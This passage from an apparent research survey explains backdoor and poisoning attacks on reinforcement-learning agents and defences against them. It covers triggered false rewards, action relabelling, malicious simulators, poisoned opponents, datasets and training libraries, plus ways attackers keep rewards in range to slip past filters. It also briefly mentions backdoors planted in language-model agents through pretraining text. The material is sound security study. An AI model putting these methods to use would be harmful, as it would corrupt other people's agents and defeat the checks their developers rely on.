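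In one of these MDPs, the trigger doesn't reliably produce the target action. Taking the target action at the start earns c and ends the episode. Another action earns −c but lets the episode continue, and if the trigger stays present, the agent can then earn c at every later step by taking the target action. With γ = 0.9, those later rewards are worth 9c, so starting with the other action is worth 8c, while starting with the target action is worth only c. Raising c doesn't help, because it raises both values in proportion.

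In the other MDP, the attack can fail to preserve normal performance. A fast and a slow route lead to the same goal, and the slow route passes through one more state where the agent might meet the trigger and collect c. The agent may therefore learn to take the slow route even when no trigger is present. In this example, where reaching the goal also earns c, the slow route has the higher return only if γ is greater than 1 minus the poisoning rate. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, γ must exceed 0.995, so the problem should be rare unless c is much larger than the task's own rewards.

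SleeperNets avoids both problems by making the false reward depend on what happens next. In a triggered state the reward becomes:

r = 1[a = a†] − γ · V(s′)

The first term is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 otherwise, and V(s′) is the expected return from the next state. To value an action, the agent adds the discounted value of the next state to the reward, so the two V terms cancel. The target action then has a value of 1 and every other action has a value of 0, whatever happens next. A matching correction to the reward one step earlier keeps the triggered state from changing the value of the clean state before it. Rathbun and colleagues proved that any policy that is optimal in the altered task always takes the target action when the trigger is present, and is also optimal in the original task.

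The attacker doesn't know V, but can estimate it once the episode is over by taking the discounted sum of the rewards the agent went on to collect. SleeperNets therefore alters the stored trajectory, whereas a TrojDRL attacker has to choose the false reward while the episode is running. Both attackers need the same access to the training computer.

Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on six tasks that included driving, robot navigation and bitcoin trading. Its success rate was 100% in all six, averaged over three runs, and the agents kept at least 96.5% of their normal return. The success rate of TrojDRL without forced actions ranged from 57% to 99.8%.

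These results are for the best settings in each task, and other settings sometimes failed. In the car-racing game, the success rate was about 23% when the attacker left out the correction for future value. One setting in bitcoin trading averaged 66.7%, and the spread suggests that the attack succeeded completely in two runs and failed in the third. An attacker who has only one chance at the victim's training run can't choose the best setting afterwards. The lowest poisoning rates also depended on the attacker measuring the success rate during training and stopping the poisoning whenever it reached 100%.

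### Why attackers care about reward limits

An attacker may need very large rewards to cancel out the value of future rewards. In a later paper, Rathbun and colleagues illustrate this with a one-decision MDP. The ordinary action leads to a state called Prosper, where the agent earns 1 at every later step. The target action ends the episode with no reward. With γ = 0.9, the ordinary action is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which is γ/(1 − γ), or 9.

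To make the target action best when the trigger is present, a SleeperNets attacker must report a reward of −9 for the ordinary action. A TrojDRL attacker needs c to be above 4.5, so that the target action's value, c, exceeds the ordinary action's, 9 − c. If γ is 0.99, the ordinary action is worth 99, so the SleeperNets reward becomes −99 and c must exceed 49.5. These values are far outside the range of the task's true rewards, which all lie between 0 and 1.

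In Q\*bert, the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the two attacks produced rewards from −5 to +6. A simple range check would expose both attacks without false alarms. Many training programs also clip or rescale rewards to keep learning stable, so the victim may defeat the attacks by accident.

If the attacker must keep rewards between 0 and 1, it can raise the target action's immediate reward to at most 1 and lower the ordinary action's to no less than 0. The ordinary action is still worth 9 because it leads to Prosper, while the target action is worth 1. Forcing the agent to take the target action during training doesn't change these values. It only makes the agent learn more quickly that the target action is worth 1.

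| Attack | Value of ordinary action | Value of target action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| SleeperNets, unlimited rewards | 0 | 1 |
| SleeperNets or TrojDRL, rewards from 0 to 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Q-Incept, rewards from 0 to 1 | 9 | 10 |

The limits also matter in larger tasks. In Highway Merge, a simulated motorway where an agent earns a total reward of about 15 per episode, SleeperNets reached 99.3% with a base reward of 10 for the target action, but never exceeded 33.5% with a base reward of 5.

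### Falsifying what the agent did

The last row of the table shows Q-Incept, an attack that Rathbun and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. It alters the recorded action as well as the observation and the reward. Suppose the agent takes the ordinary action and reaches Prosper. The attacker adds the trigger to the stored observation, replaces the recorded action with the target action, and sets the reward to 1. In the altered record, the target action earned 1 and led to Prosper, so it appears to be worth 1 + 9 = 10. The ordinary action is still worth 9, so the agent learns to prefer the target action when the trigger is present. At test time, the target action still ends the episode with no reward.

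The attacker in the study by Rangi and colleagues also replaced actions, but carried out the new ones in the environment. A Q-Incept attacker changes only the record, so nobody watching the agent during training would see it do anything odd.

The attack works best on steps where the agent did well, so the attacker has to identify them. The attacker trains a separate Q-network on the agent's clean experience to estimate how much better or worse than usual each action was, and is most likely to add the trigger to steps where the difference is large in either direction. If the action was good, the attacker relabels it as the target action and gives it the highest reward seen so far. If it was bad, the attacker leaves the action unchanged and gives it the lowest reward seen so far, which teaches the agent not to ignore the trigger. In most tasks the attacker relabelled about half of the poisoned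 steps.

Rathbun and colleagues proved that this approach can satisfy both aims in any MDP while keeping rewards within their natural range. The proof assumes the attacker knows the true Q-values. The attack they tested estimates those values and uses somewhat stronger false rewards, because these worked better in practice. The proof therefore gives a reason to expect the tested attack to work, but doesn't strictly apply to it.

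### Seven tasks under the same reward limits

Rathbun and colleagues compared the three attacks in seven tasks and limited each attack to rewards within the range the attacker had observed. They trained the agents with PPO, a widely used deep RL algorithm, and averaged the results over five runs with different random seeds. The table gives the attack success rates at the higher of the two poisoning rates they tried.

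| Task | Target action | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | Move right | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | Move down | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | Do nothing | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 | Do nothing | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
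| Highway Merge | Merge right | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The advantage is large even given the variation between runs, which was wide for the older attacks (SleeperNets had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points in Q\*bert). To check that relabelling was responsible, Rathbun and colleagues ran Q-Incept without changing any actions on CAGE-2, a simulation of defending a computer network, and the success rate stayed below 5%.

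In Q\*bert, the attack needed much less poison than the table shows. It succeeded 98.3% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.03%, but only 21.1% of the time at 0.01%. It also succeeded 92.6% of the time against DQN, an algorithm that stores and reuses old experience, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. In the DQN attack, the attacker altered records when the agent drew them from storage, because records poisoned early in training may become less effective as the policy changes.

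In most tasks, agents still performed well without the trigger, though Pacman is an exception. At the 0.1% poisoning rate, Pacman agents under Q-Incept scored 457 on average without the trigger, compared with 585 under SleeperNets, and the attack's success rate was only 60.1%. Q-Incept also slows training, which a victim might notice. On Q\*bert, training the extra Q-network reduced the speed to 730 simulation steps per second, from 1,038 under SleeperNets, although Rathbun and colleagues think that training the Q-network in parallel with the agent would recover much of the lost speed.

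In Safety Car and CAGE-2, Rathbun and colleagues added an extra input to the agent's observations and switched it on as the trigger. Clean and triggered states therefore never overlap, so the experiment compares the poisoning methods rather than the triggers. This setup is convenient for the attacker, but few real agents will have a spare input to use.

### Why some tasks resist

The easiest tasks to attack are those in which a single bad action does little damage. Breakout is one, and Safety Car is another because its robotic car accelerates so weakly that one unwanted push hardly matters. In Frogger, by contrast, moving down at the wrong moment can lose the game at once. The damage done by the target action likewise determined how much an attacker had to change the rewards to force a target policy.

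Highway Merge was the hardest task. The agent has to merge left, and merging right can cause a crash that ends the episode. The task's rewards are all positive, so an attacker who stays within their range cannot punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. Agents also learn the task in about 100,000 steps, compared with 10 million or more for the Atari games, so the attacker's Q-network has little time to become accurate.

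Rathbun and colleagues tested the last explanation by giving the attacker a fully trained Q-network. The attack's success rate rose from 61.6% to 93.4%. Much of the resistance therefore came from the attacker's poor estimates, and an attacker who could practise on a copy of the task beforehand would overcome most of it. Even so, the attack needed to poison one step in ten, far more than in the other tasks.

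They are less sure about CAGE-2, but suggest that it may resist the attack because many actions are available and doing nothing is a bad choice in every state. Raising the poisoning rate overcame this resistance. The success rate was 30.6% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 93.2% at 1% and 100% at 1.5%. The success rates of SleeperNets and TrojDRL stayed below 6% even at a poisoning rate of 2%.

Rathbun and colleagues suggest that designers might be able to weaken backdoors through task design. Natural candidates would be avoiding negative rewards and ending an episode when the agent makes a serious mistake. The evidence comes from one task, and the better-prepared attacker succeeded on that task too.

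### Designing the trigger

Q-Incept works with any trigger, so an attacker can choose one that survives a particular filter on the agent's observations. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for triggers that the agent learns more easily. They studied agents that receive a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and used an unusual value for one of those numbers as the trigger. They optimised when to start poisoning, which number to change and what value to give it.

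The attacker first waits until a statistical test on recent scores shows that the agent's performance has stopped improving. Poisoning from the start of training can prevent the agent from learning to perform well when the trigger is absent. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the attack success rate rose quickly but normal performance stayed near zero. The attacker then uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to estimate how strongly each number in the agent's input influences its choices. The attacker picks the most influential number and searches for the value that pushes the agent's current policy furthest towards the target action. To poison training, the attacker combines forced actions with high rewards, typically the largest reward the agent had earned before the attack began.

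The choice of trigger value mattered most. Li and colleagues combined attack success and normal performance into a score between 0 and 1. In four tasks, the optimised value scored above 0.97, the midpoint of the normal range scored between 0.71 and 0.90, and a random value scored below 0.30. Changing more numbers at once did not improve the score.

Li and colleagues also compared TooBadRL with five other attacks on nine simulated control tasks and three learning algorithms. TooBadRL had the best combined score in every task, though sometimes narrowly (0.743 against 0.740 in LunarLander). It had the highest attack success rate in five of the nine tasks. Li and colleagues count a sixth, Half-Cheetah, but their results for the three algorithms on that task average 73%, not the 83% they report. The victim's learning algorithm made a larger difference than the choice of attack. Success rates ranged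 from 87% to 100% against PPO and from 54% to 74% against A2C, an older method whose agents were also worse at their normal tasks.

The attack needs a lot of access. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who doesn't know the structure of the agent's network, but their search for the best trigger value follows the gradient of the policy, which requires that network or a close copy of it. The search must also be precise. When they added random noise to it, the combined score fell to about 0.83–0.86 at a noise level of 0.05 and below 0.2 in several tasks at 0.10.

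A simpler attack, which changes only the rewards, may still do a lot of damage. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors this way in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*. An attacker who can change only rewards can't add a trigger to the observations, so the trigger has to be something the agent already encounters in training. The simulated robots Hopper and Walker2D lost only 2.18% and 4.59% of their normal performance without the trigger, but up to 82.31% and 71.27% with it. These figures aren't comparable with attack success rates, because a walking robot can lose most of its return by falling over, whether or not it did what the attacker wanted.

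### A backdoor in a physical robot

In simulation, the attacker can usually add exactly the same trigger every time. With a real camera, a printed pattern looks different as the distance, angle and light change. Robots also tend to have several sensors, and a pattern on the floor changes the camera image but not the laser rangefinder's readings. The agent therefore receives the same pattern with many different distance readings.

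In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser rangefinder. They trained its navigation policy in simulation and then ran it on the physical robot, with a printed patch on the floor as the trigger. Depending on the backdoor, the patch was supposed to make the robot turn left, turn right, stop or drive straight towards obstacles.

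Their attack trains the agent on many similar patches from an image-generating model, so that the backdoor does not depend on one exact pattern. They also vary the patches' size, brightness and contrast, and sometimes cover part of them. Like BadRL, the attack concentrates on important moments, poisoning the 5% of steps where the outcome differed most from the agent's prediction.

| Attack | Reached goal without patch (PPO) | Attack success (PPO) | Attack success (TRPO) |
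|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues | 89.1% | 83.5% | 76.3% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 46.5% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 11.9% |

TRPO is a related learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The older attacks had the same 5% poisoning rate and the same variations in the patch's appearance. Yet SleeperNets, which had scored 100% in its designers' simulations, came last here, while BadRL, which had done worst in those simulations, came second. The ranking of these attacks evidently depends on the task, the version of each attack and who sets up the comparison.

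Each part of the new attack contributed to its success. The success rate against PPO fell from 83.5% to 43.4% with a single fixed patch, to 56.7% without the variations in appearance, and to 51.6% when the attacker poisoned random steps. The last result supports BadRL's idea of concentrating on important states, which had looked doubtful in simulation.

The comparison favours the new attack in one respect. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only add triggers to a small share of the training data, but their procedure also includes a separate training step that pushes the policy directly towards the target behaviour whenever the patch is in view. An attacker who can add this step controls part of the training program and does not need to influence the agent indirectly through false rewards. TrojDRL and SleeperNets work through the data that the victim's own algorithm learns from.

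The attack also used far more poison than most attacks in simulation, where rates well below 1% were often enough. Raising the rate from 10% to 15% increased the attack's success rate only from 88.7% to 89.4%. At 15%, the robot reached its goal without the patch only 81.6% of the time, compared with 91.1% for the clean policy.

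## Poison from shared data, simulators, other agents and code

Most attackers in the previous section needed access to the computer where the victim trains its agent. An outsider can instead supply something the victim chooses to use: an opponent to practise against, a simulator, a dataset or training software. An opponent gives the attacker the least control, because it can only make its own moves. A simulator also determines what the agent observes and what the agent's actions do. A dataset lets the attacker falsify the rewards as well, but only before training starts. Training software can alter everything the agent learns from, each time anyone uses it.

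### Opponents whose moves are the trigger

In a two-player game, an ordinary move by one player can trigger a backdoor in the other. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in four games between simulated robots, with agents that play to win until the opponent stands still, and then try to lose. Wang and colleagues first trained one agent to win and another to lose as quickly as possible. They then recorded games in which a player switched from the winning agent to the losing one when the trigger appeared, and trained a single network to imitate the recordings. They used an LSTM, a network with memory, because the backdoored agent has to keep losing after the trigger has gone.

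When the opponent showed the trigger, the victim's share of wins fell by 17 to 37 percentage points, but the opponent did not always win more. In a race between two humanoid robots, the victim's share of wins fell from 47.1% to 9.9% and the opponent's fell from 52.2% to 20.8%, because most games ended in a tie.

This attacker fully trains the agent before giving it to the victim, so the opponent's moves matter only after training. *PolicyCleanse* (2022), a detector discussed later, targets this kind of backdoor.

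Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fox in the Henhouse* that an opponent can also plant the backdoor. The attacker publishes a trained opponent, and the victim downloads it to practise against. The opponent sees only what any player sees and makes only legal moves. It usually plays to win, but occasionally it gives the trigger by doing nothing for four steps. If the victim responds by also doing nothing for four steps, the opponent starts losing on purpose. In Pong it avoids the ball, in Boxing it moves its head into the victim's fist, and in Surround it steers into the nearest wall. It returns to normal play after giving away a set amount of reward.

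The victim's rewards are accurate throughout. It scores more after standing still, so it learns to stand still when it sees the trigger. A teammate can instead lower the victim's score by playing badly whenever the victim fails to respond to the trigger. In a four-player volleyball version of Pong, this worked 41.7% of the time.

The table gives results for agents trained with PPO. The opponent had a 3% chance of starting a trigger at each step of normal play. The returns are for the networks with a memory. The last two columns show results against a later opponent that spent 10% or 30% of its steps on the trigger.

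| Game | Success, no memory | Success, with memory | Return, no trigger | Return, 10% | Return, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34.4% | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | 35.0% | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround | 67.3% | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

Liu and colleagues summarise the attack as corrupting 3% of the data, succeeding more than 90% of the time and cutting the return by more than 80%. The last two figures are peaks. Only one combination of game, network and algorithm exceeded 90% success, and the return fell by more than 80% only when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on the trigger. The 3% also understates the amount of poison. Each trigger lasts four steps, so trigger moves can make up about a tenth of the training games, and the deliberate losing adds to that.

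Even so, the attack nearly matched one that requires far more access. In Boxing, Wang and colleagues' method succeeded 93.6% of the time at the same 3% rate. Timing the trigger more carefully did not help. In Pong, an attacker that learned when to show the trigger got the desired response more than 80% of the time during training, but only 12% to 26% of the time afterwards. It had learned to pick moments when standing still did the victim no harm.

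Liu and colleagues argue that users would struggle to notice the attack during training, but their measurements give this mixed support. In Surround, episodes lasted an average of 1,837 steps with a 1% trigger rate, compared with 1,241 in clean training. In Pong, a 3% trigger rate lowered the return of a network with no memory from 18.9 to 15.3 when the trigger was absent. A user could spot these differences only by training a second agent against a trusted opponent.

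Further training removed little of the backdoor. Liu and colleagues gave the Surround agent with a memory another 128,000 steps of training against normal opponents. The attack success rate fell from 83.2% to 69.5%, with almost no improvement over the last 25,000 steps. With the trigger present on 30% of steps, the agent's return rose from 0.7 to 3.1, still far below the 9.4 it earned without the trigger.

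Wang and colleagues had found similar results. Further training on normal games raised the victim's win rate against opponents showing the trigger by 7 to 15 percentage points in three games and lowered it by 5 points in the fourth. Another 500 rounds of training changed almost nothing. They suggest that normal opponents seldom show the trigger, so the victim has little chance to unlearn its response.

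### Simulators that leave the rewards alone

Many robotics simulators receive an action and return the next state, and the user's own code then calculates the reward. A malicious simulator of this kind cannot see or change the rewards, but *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that it can still plant a backdoor. The attack, Daze, punishes the agent by making its actions random.

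On a small share of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the observation it returns. If the agent takes the target action, the simulator does not carry it out and instead returns the same state without the trigger. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces the agent's next few actions with random ones. Random actions do badly in almost any task worth learning, so the user's reward code correctly returns low rewards. Suppose normal play from some state is worth 10, and a few random steps reduce this to 7. When the trigger is present, the target action is worth about 10 and every other action about 7.

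Rathbun and colleagues proved for Daze, as for SleeperNets, that an optimal agent always obeys the trigger and still does the original task as well as possible. The proof assumes that acting at random is never part of the best policy. It also assumes that, after the target action, the simulator carries out the action the agent would have taken without the trigger. A real simulator cannot query the agent for that action, so the version they tested shows the agent the state again.

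Daze succeeded 92% to 99% of the time on three simulated robots with the trigger on 1% of steps, and at least 97.6% of the time in four Atari games with the trigger on 0.3% of steps. In all seven tasks, the agents' average return without the trigger was at most about 6% below that of clean agents. The random steps add more poison, up to 2% of all steps for the simulated robots and 0.23% for the games. TrojDRL and SleeperNets did much worse on the simulated robots even though they could change rewards. However, Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt both attacks to continuous actions, and better adaptations may exist.

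Rathbun and colleagues also transferred two poisoned agents to physical robots, with a foam cross hanging from the ceiling as the trigger. The first drove into another robot at a crossroads. The second, which was carrying a ball on a plate, turned sharply and dropped it. They give videos and recorded speeds but no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the backdoor works outside simulation.

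A check on the rewards would find nothing wrong. Some other defences compare suspicious observations with clean ones, but a victim whose only simulator is malicious has no clean observations. The attack may also be hard to see in the simulator's output, because developers often add noise to observations and actions to prepare robots for imperfect sensors and motors, a practice called domain randomisation. The trigger and the random actions could be mistaken for this noise, although Rathbun and colleagues did not test how well it would hide them. Poisoned world models, which are simulators learned from data, raise related problems that are better discussed with the filters for transitions.

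### Datasets that anyone can publish

An attacker who publishes a dataset for offline RL does not know which algorithm will use it and cannot influence training. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, planted backdoors under these conditions. Their attacker wants the agent to do as badly as possible when the trigger is present, so needs to know which actions are worst. The dataset is a poor guide to this because it usually comes from a reasonably good policy. The attacker therefore trains an agent on the same data to get the lowest possible return.

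The attacker then selects a tenth of the records at random. In each one, they add the trigger to the observation, replace the recorded action with the bad agent's choice, and set the reward just above the 75th percentile of rewards in the clean dataset, so that it stays within the normal range.

Gong and colleagues tested nine offline algorithms on three simulated robots and a lane-keeping car. For the car, the trigger was a white patch covering less than 1% of the image. For the robots, it was three sensor readings, each set to its median value so as not to stand out. Without the trigger, poisoned agents lost 3.4% of their performance on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps in a row, they lost 63.2%, 53.9% and 64.7% in the robot tasks and 47.4% in the driving task, on a scale from the worst agent to the best clean one. When it appeared 20 separate times for one step each, the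 robot agents lost between 13% and 28%.

In a separate comparison, the trigger reduced the performance of clean agents by 3.3% and that of poisoned agents by 27.4%, so most of the drop in poisoned agents was due to the poisoning. Gong and colleagues conclude that none of the nine algorithms is immune, but some agents were hardly affected. For example, a driving agent trained with an algorithm called IQL lost only 9.1% in the 20-step test.

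They then trained the poisoned agents further on clean records, for a tenth as long as the original training. Performance with the trigger present changed by 3.4%, 8.1%, −0.9% and 1.2% in the four tasks. Two standard tools for finding poisoned data also did badly on the robots, catching between 7% and 36% of the triggered observations on average. The white patch in the driving images was easier to find, and for one of the nine algorithms, one tool identified every triggered image without a false alarm.

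A poisoning rate of 10% is high compared with most backdoor attacks on online agents. It would be hard to reach by adding a few records to someone else's dataset, but an attacker who publishes the whole dataset can reach it easily.

Language models also learn from shared data before any RL begins. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that ordinary prose in public training text can plant an effective backdoor in a language-model agent, and that the attack works better on larger models. Later RL on clean tasks may strengthen such a backdoor, according to *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026).

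### Software that poisons every training run

Developers usually build training programs from other people's libraries. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who compromises one component, the rollout buffer, which stores an agent's recent experience until the next update. The altered buffer changes some observations and rewards before the agent learns from them.

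In six Atari games, the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 100%, and was within four percentage points of TrojDRL's in every game. This is unsurprising, because both attacks alter the training data in much the same way and differ mainly in how the attacker gets in. Vyas and colleagues describe their attacker as needing far less access than earlier ones. That is true of access to the victim's own computer and code, since the victim installs the buffer voluntarily. Once installed, however, the buffer can change the same observations and rewards as an intruder could.

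If a victim discovers the backdoor and trains a new agent from scratch with the same buffer, the buffer plants the backdoor again, even if the new agent has a different network design. Vyas and colleagues infer this from how the attack works. Their experiments with defences used a different attack, which edits the weights of a finished agent. The inference is sound, but a victim who retrained with independent software would avoid the backdoor.

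Inspecting the dataset or environment does not solve this problem, because the records are clean until the buffer alters them. A filter placed after the buffer might catch some altered records, but the buffer would keep producing more. The victim could instead test the software by comparing the records that go into the buffer with those that come out, which would expose the changes.

### Checking where things come from

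Provenance checks establish who made something and whether anyone has changed it since. Shared data, simulators, other agents and code each need a different check, and an attacker who expects the check can get round it.

| Source of the poison | Check | How an attacker could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent or teammate | Accept only network weights, with no extra code | Train one network to do both the normal play and the deliberate losing |
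| Simulator | Read the source code | Disguise the attack as domain randomisation |
| Dataset | Compare the file's hash with the one its owner published | Publish the poisoned dataset as its owner |
| Training software | Verify each component and record its origin | Compromise the component before its official release |

The check on opponents is based on a limitation that Liu and colleagues describe, which is that their opponent needs code beyond an ordinary neural network to track its rewards and switch between behaviours. The check may not protect users for long, because Wang and colleagues had already trained a single network to imitate an agent that switches between winning and losing. Users can avoid the risk by training their own opponents, but this takes time that downloading one was meant to save.

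The people who built the attacks recommended the other three checks. Rathbun and colleagues advise using open-source or in-house simulators, but concede that reading the code is not infallible. Gong and colleagues suggest that dataset owners publish a hash, a short string calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. Vyas and colleagues call for integrity checks and records of origin throughout the software supply chain. None of these studies tested its check against an attack.

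The nearest evidence comes from ordinary software. Vyas and colleagues cite a case in which a malicious package replaced a genuine one that PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, depends on. Verifying the package's origin should catch this kind of substitution. They also cite CVE-2024-3094, a 2024 case in which official releases of the compression library xz contained malicious code, so users who checked that their copy was genuine would still have installed it.

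## Filtering and correcting poisoned rewards and transitions

Provenance checks fail when a genuine source supplies poisoned data, so a defender may also need to inspect the data itself. A filter removes or corrects suspicious rewards and transitions before the agent learns from them. It needs something to compare them with, such as the rules of the task, earlier data or a source the attacker cannot reach.

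### Impossible rewards

Rathbun and colleagues describe the simplest filter, a range check that rejects any reward outside the range the task can produce. It would expose the TrojDRL and SleeperNets attacks in Q\*bert, and it never rejects a true reward if the defender knows the correct range.

Clipping instead moves an impossible reward to the nearest possible value and lets training continue. The altered record still contains the trigger and a reward that favours the target action, which may be enough for the attack to succeed. In the example with the Prosper state, clipping defeats both attacks whenever γ is above 0.5, but in Breakout both still succeeded at least 99% of the time with rewards inside the possible range. An impossible reward is also evidence of an intruder or a bug, so stopping to investigate is safer than clipping.

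An attacker who expects a range check can keep the poisoned values inside the range, as Q-Incept and the poisoned offline datasets of Gong and colleagues do. Filters on rewards cannot catch malicious simulators or opponents, because these leave the rewards accurate.

### Unusual rewards

A stricter filter also rejects rewards that are possible but unusual. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* tests one on a wireless controller whose reward is mainly the data rate. The filter starts with the mean and standard deviation of ten rewards collected before any poisoning. It clips each new reward to the range −2 to 2, then discards the step if the clipped reward is more than two standard deviations from the running mean. Accepted rewards update the mean and standard deviation, so the filter can follow gradual changes.

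Against the study's sign-flipping attack, the agent had a higher data rate throughout training with the filter than without it, even when the limit was only one standard deviation. The study shows the filter's results only against this attack. In one setting, the other attack, which shrinks good rewards, held back learning more than sign-flipping did. It would probably also be harder to filter, because a reward reduced by 10% looks much like an ordinary fluctuation.

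The attacker follows the agent's progress but ignores the filter. An attacker who accounted for it could keep every false reward within two standard deviations of the running mean, or shift the rewards slowly so that the mean moves with them. Clipping rewards before filtering them also helps the attacker, because it turns a false reward of 100 into a 2, which the filter may then accept as high but genuine.

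Outlier filters can also discard true rewards in RL, because the most informative rewards are often rare. In the five-state corridor, ten steps that miss the goal all give −0.1, so their standard deviation is zero. The filter would discard both the attacker's reward of 0.9 for hitting the wall and the true reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Robust regression limits the influence of outlying rewards instead of deleting them.

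### Working back to the true rewards

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) proposes a defence that tries to infer the true rewards. It assumes the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards, measured by the sum of squared differences, that puts the target policy ahead of every other policy by a margin ε. Such an attacker stops as soon as the margin is reached, so at least one other policy ends up exactly ε behind. The policies exactly ε behind are those whose returns the attacker may have had to lower.

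The agent can't recover the true rewards exactly, but it can work out which ones are possible and prepare for the worst of them:

maximise over π the minimum over R of ρ(π, R), subject to R̂ = A(R, π†, ε)

Here R̂ is the poisoned reward function the agent sees, and A(R, π†, ε) is the poisoned reward function the attacker would produce from true rewards R. The score ρ is the expected return multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts it on the same scale as a single reward. The agent can find the target policy π† by computing the best policy under R̂.

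A task with one state and two actions shows how this works. Suppose the target action truly earns 0, the other action earns 1, and ε is 0.1. The attacker's smallest successful change makes the rewards 0.55 and 0.45. The agent can infer that the true rewards are 0.55 − α and 0.45 + α, where α is unknown but not negative. If the agent takes the target action more than half the time, a large α could make its true score arbitrarily low. The defended agent therefore takes each action half the time, so that α cancels out and its true score is 0.5, compared with 0 for the target policy and 1 for the best policy.

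In larger tasks, the agent also has to consider how often each policy visits each state. Let ψ be the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the true rewards equal R̂ plus some non-negative multiple of ψ(rival) − ψ(target) for each rival that is exactly ε behind. It is enough to consider rivals that differ from the target policy in one state. The defence chooses the policy with the highest score under R̂, subject to one linear constraint for each of these rivals:

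[ψ(rival) − ψ(target)] · ψ(π) ≥ 0

Standard software can solve this problem efficiently. The constraints ensure that undoing the attack cannot lower the chosen policy's score. The policy's true score is therefore at least its score under the poisoned rewards, which the agent can calculate.

Banihashem and colleagues illustrate the defence with four states in a row. The agent moves in its chosen direction 90% of the time and otherwise lands in one of the other states at random. The discount factor is 0.99 and the attacker's margin is 0.1.

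| State | True reward (left / right) | Poisoned reward (left / right) | Best policy | Target policy | Defended policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 / −2.5 | −2.5 / −2.5 | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.13 | Right | Right | Right |
| 3 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.07 / 0.61 | Left | Right | Left 94% of the time |
| 4 | −0.5 / −0.5 | −0.5 / 0.19 | Left | Right | Right |
| **Score, true rewards** | | | 0.34 | −0.42 | 0.03 |
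| **Score, poisoned rewards** | | | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The best policy moves back and forth between the two middle states, while the target policy keeps the agent at the right-hand end, where it loses 0.5 per step. The attacker's reward changes all make turning left in state 3 less attractive. The defended agent usually turns left there, but still goes right in state 4, where it should turn back. It recovers about 59% of the score it would otherwise have lost to the attack. Its two scores are equal because the unknown size of the attack cancels out, as in the one-state task. The paper's caption matches the target policy's two scores to the wrong reward functions, but recalculating the scores from the rewards confirms the values in the table.

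### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee sets a minimum score for the defended agent but does not ensure that it will do better than an undefended one. If actions barely affect which state comes next, and the defended policy scores nearly as well as the target policy under the poisoned rewards, the defence removes about half the damage or more. In some other tasks, the defended agent does worse under some true rewards than an agent that follows the target policy.

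The agent also has to assume an upper limit on ε. If the rewards are poisoned and the limit is high enough, the agent does as well as if it knew ε exactly. If the limit is too low, the defence returns the target policy and gives no protection. But the agent cannot tell from the rewards alone whether they have been poisoned, and if they haven't, a high limit may make it abandon the best policy. In the one-state task, if 0.55 and 0.45 were the true rewards, choosing at random would lower the agent's average reward by 0.05 per step.

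Banihashem and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can exploit this by choosing a larger margin. If the agent in the one-state task assumes that ε is at most 0.2, the attacker can disable the defence with a margin of 0.21. This means changing each reward by 0.605 instead of 0.55, a 10% increase.

A high limit does not solve the problem if the attacker stops minimising the change. Suppose the task has a third action, a decoy that truly earns 0. The attacker reports 0.6 for the target action, 0.5 for the decoy and 0.4 for the best action. Only the decoy is exactly 0.1 behind the target action, so the agent divides its time between the two. It calculates a guaranteed score of 0.55 but earns 0. This attack is about 27% larger than the smallest successful one.

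How well the defence works also depends on how the attacker measures the change to the rewards. In the journal version of the paper, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023) showed that the defence also works efficiently against attackers who minimise the total change. If the attacker instead minimises the largest single change, a natural way to avoid outlier filters, no guarantee is possible for some poisoned rewards. If the agent knows only that the attacker uses one of a broad family of measures that excludes the largest single change, a guarantee exists, but finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

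Even accidental noise weakens the defence, because the defence looks for gaps that match ε to within 0.0001. In tests on tasks with 9 and 18 states, random noise added after the attack hid some of these gaps and lowered the agent's score, though the agent still did better than without a defence. Raising the tolerance to 0.1 helped when rewards were noisy but could lower the score when they were not.

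### Playing against an attacker who watches the defence

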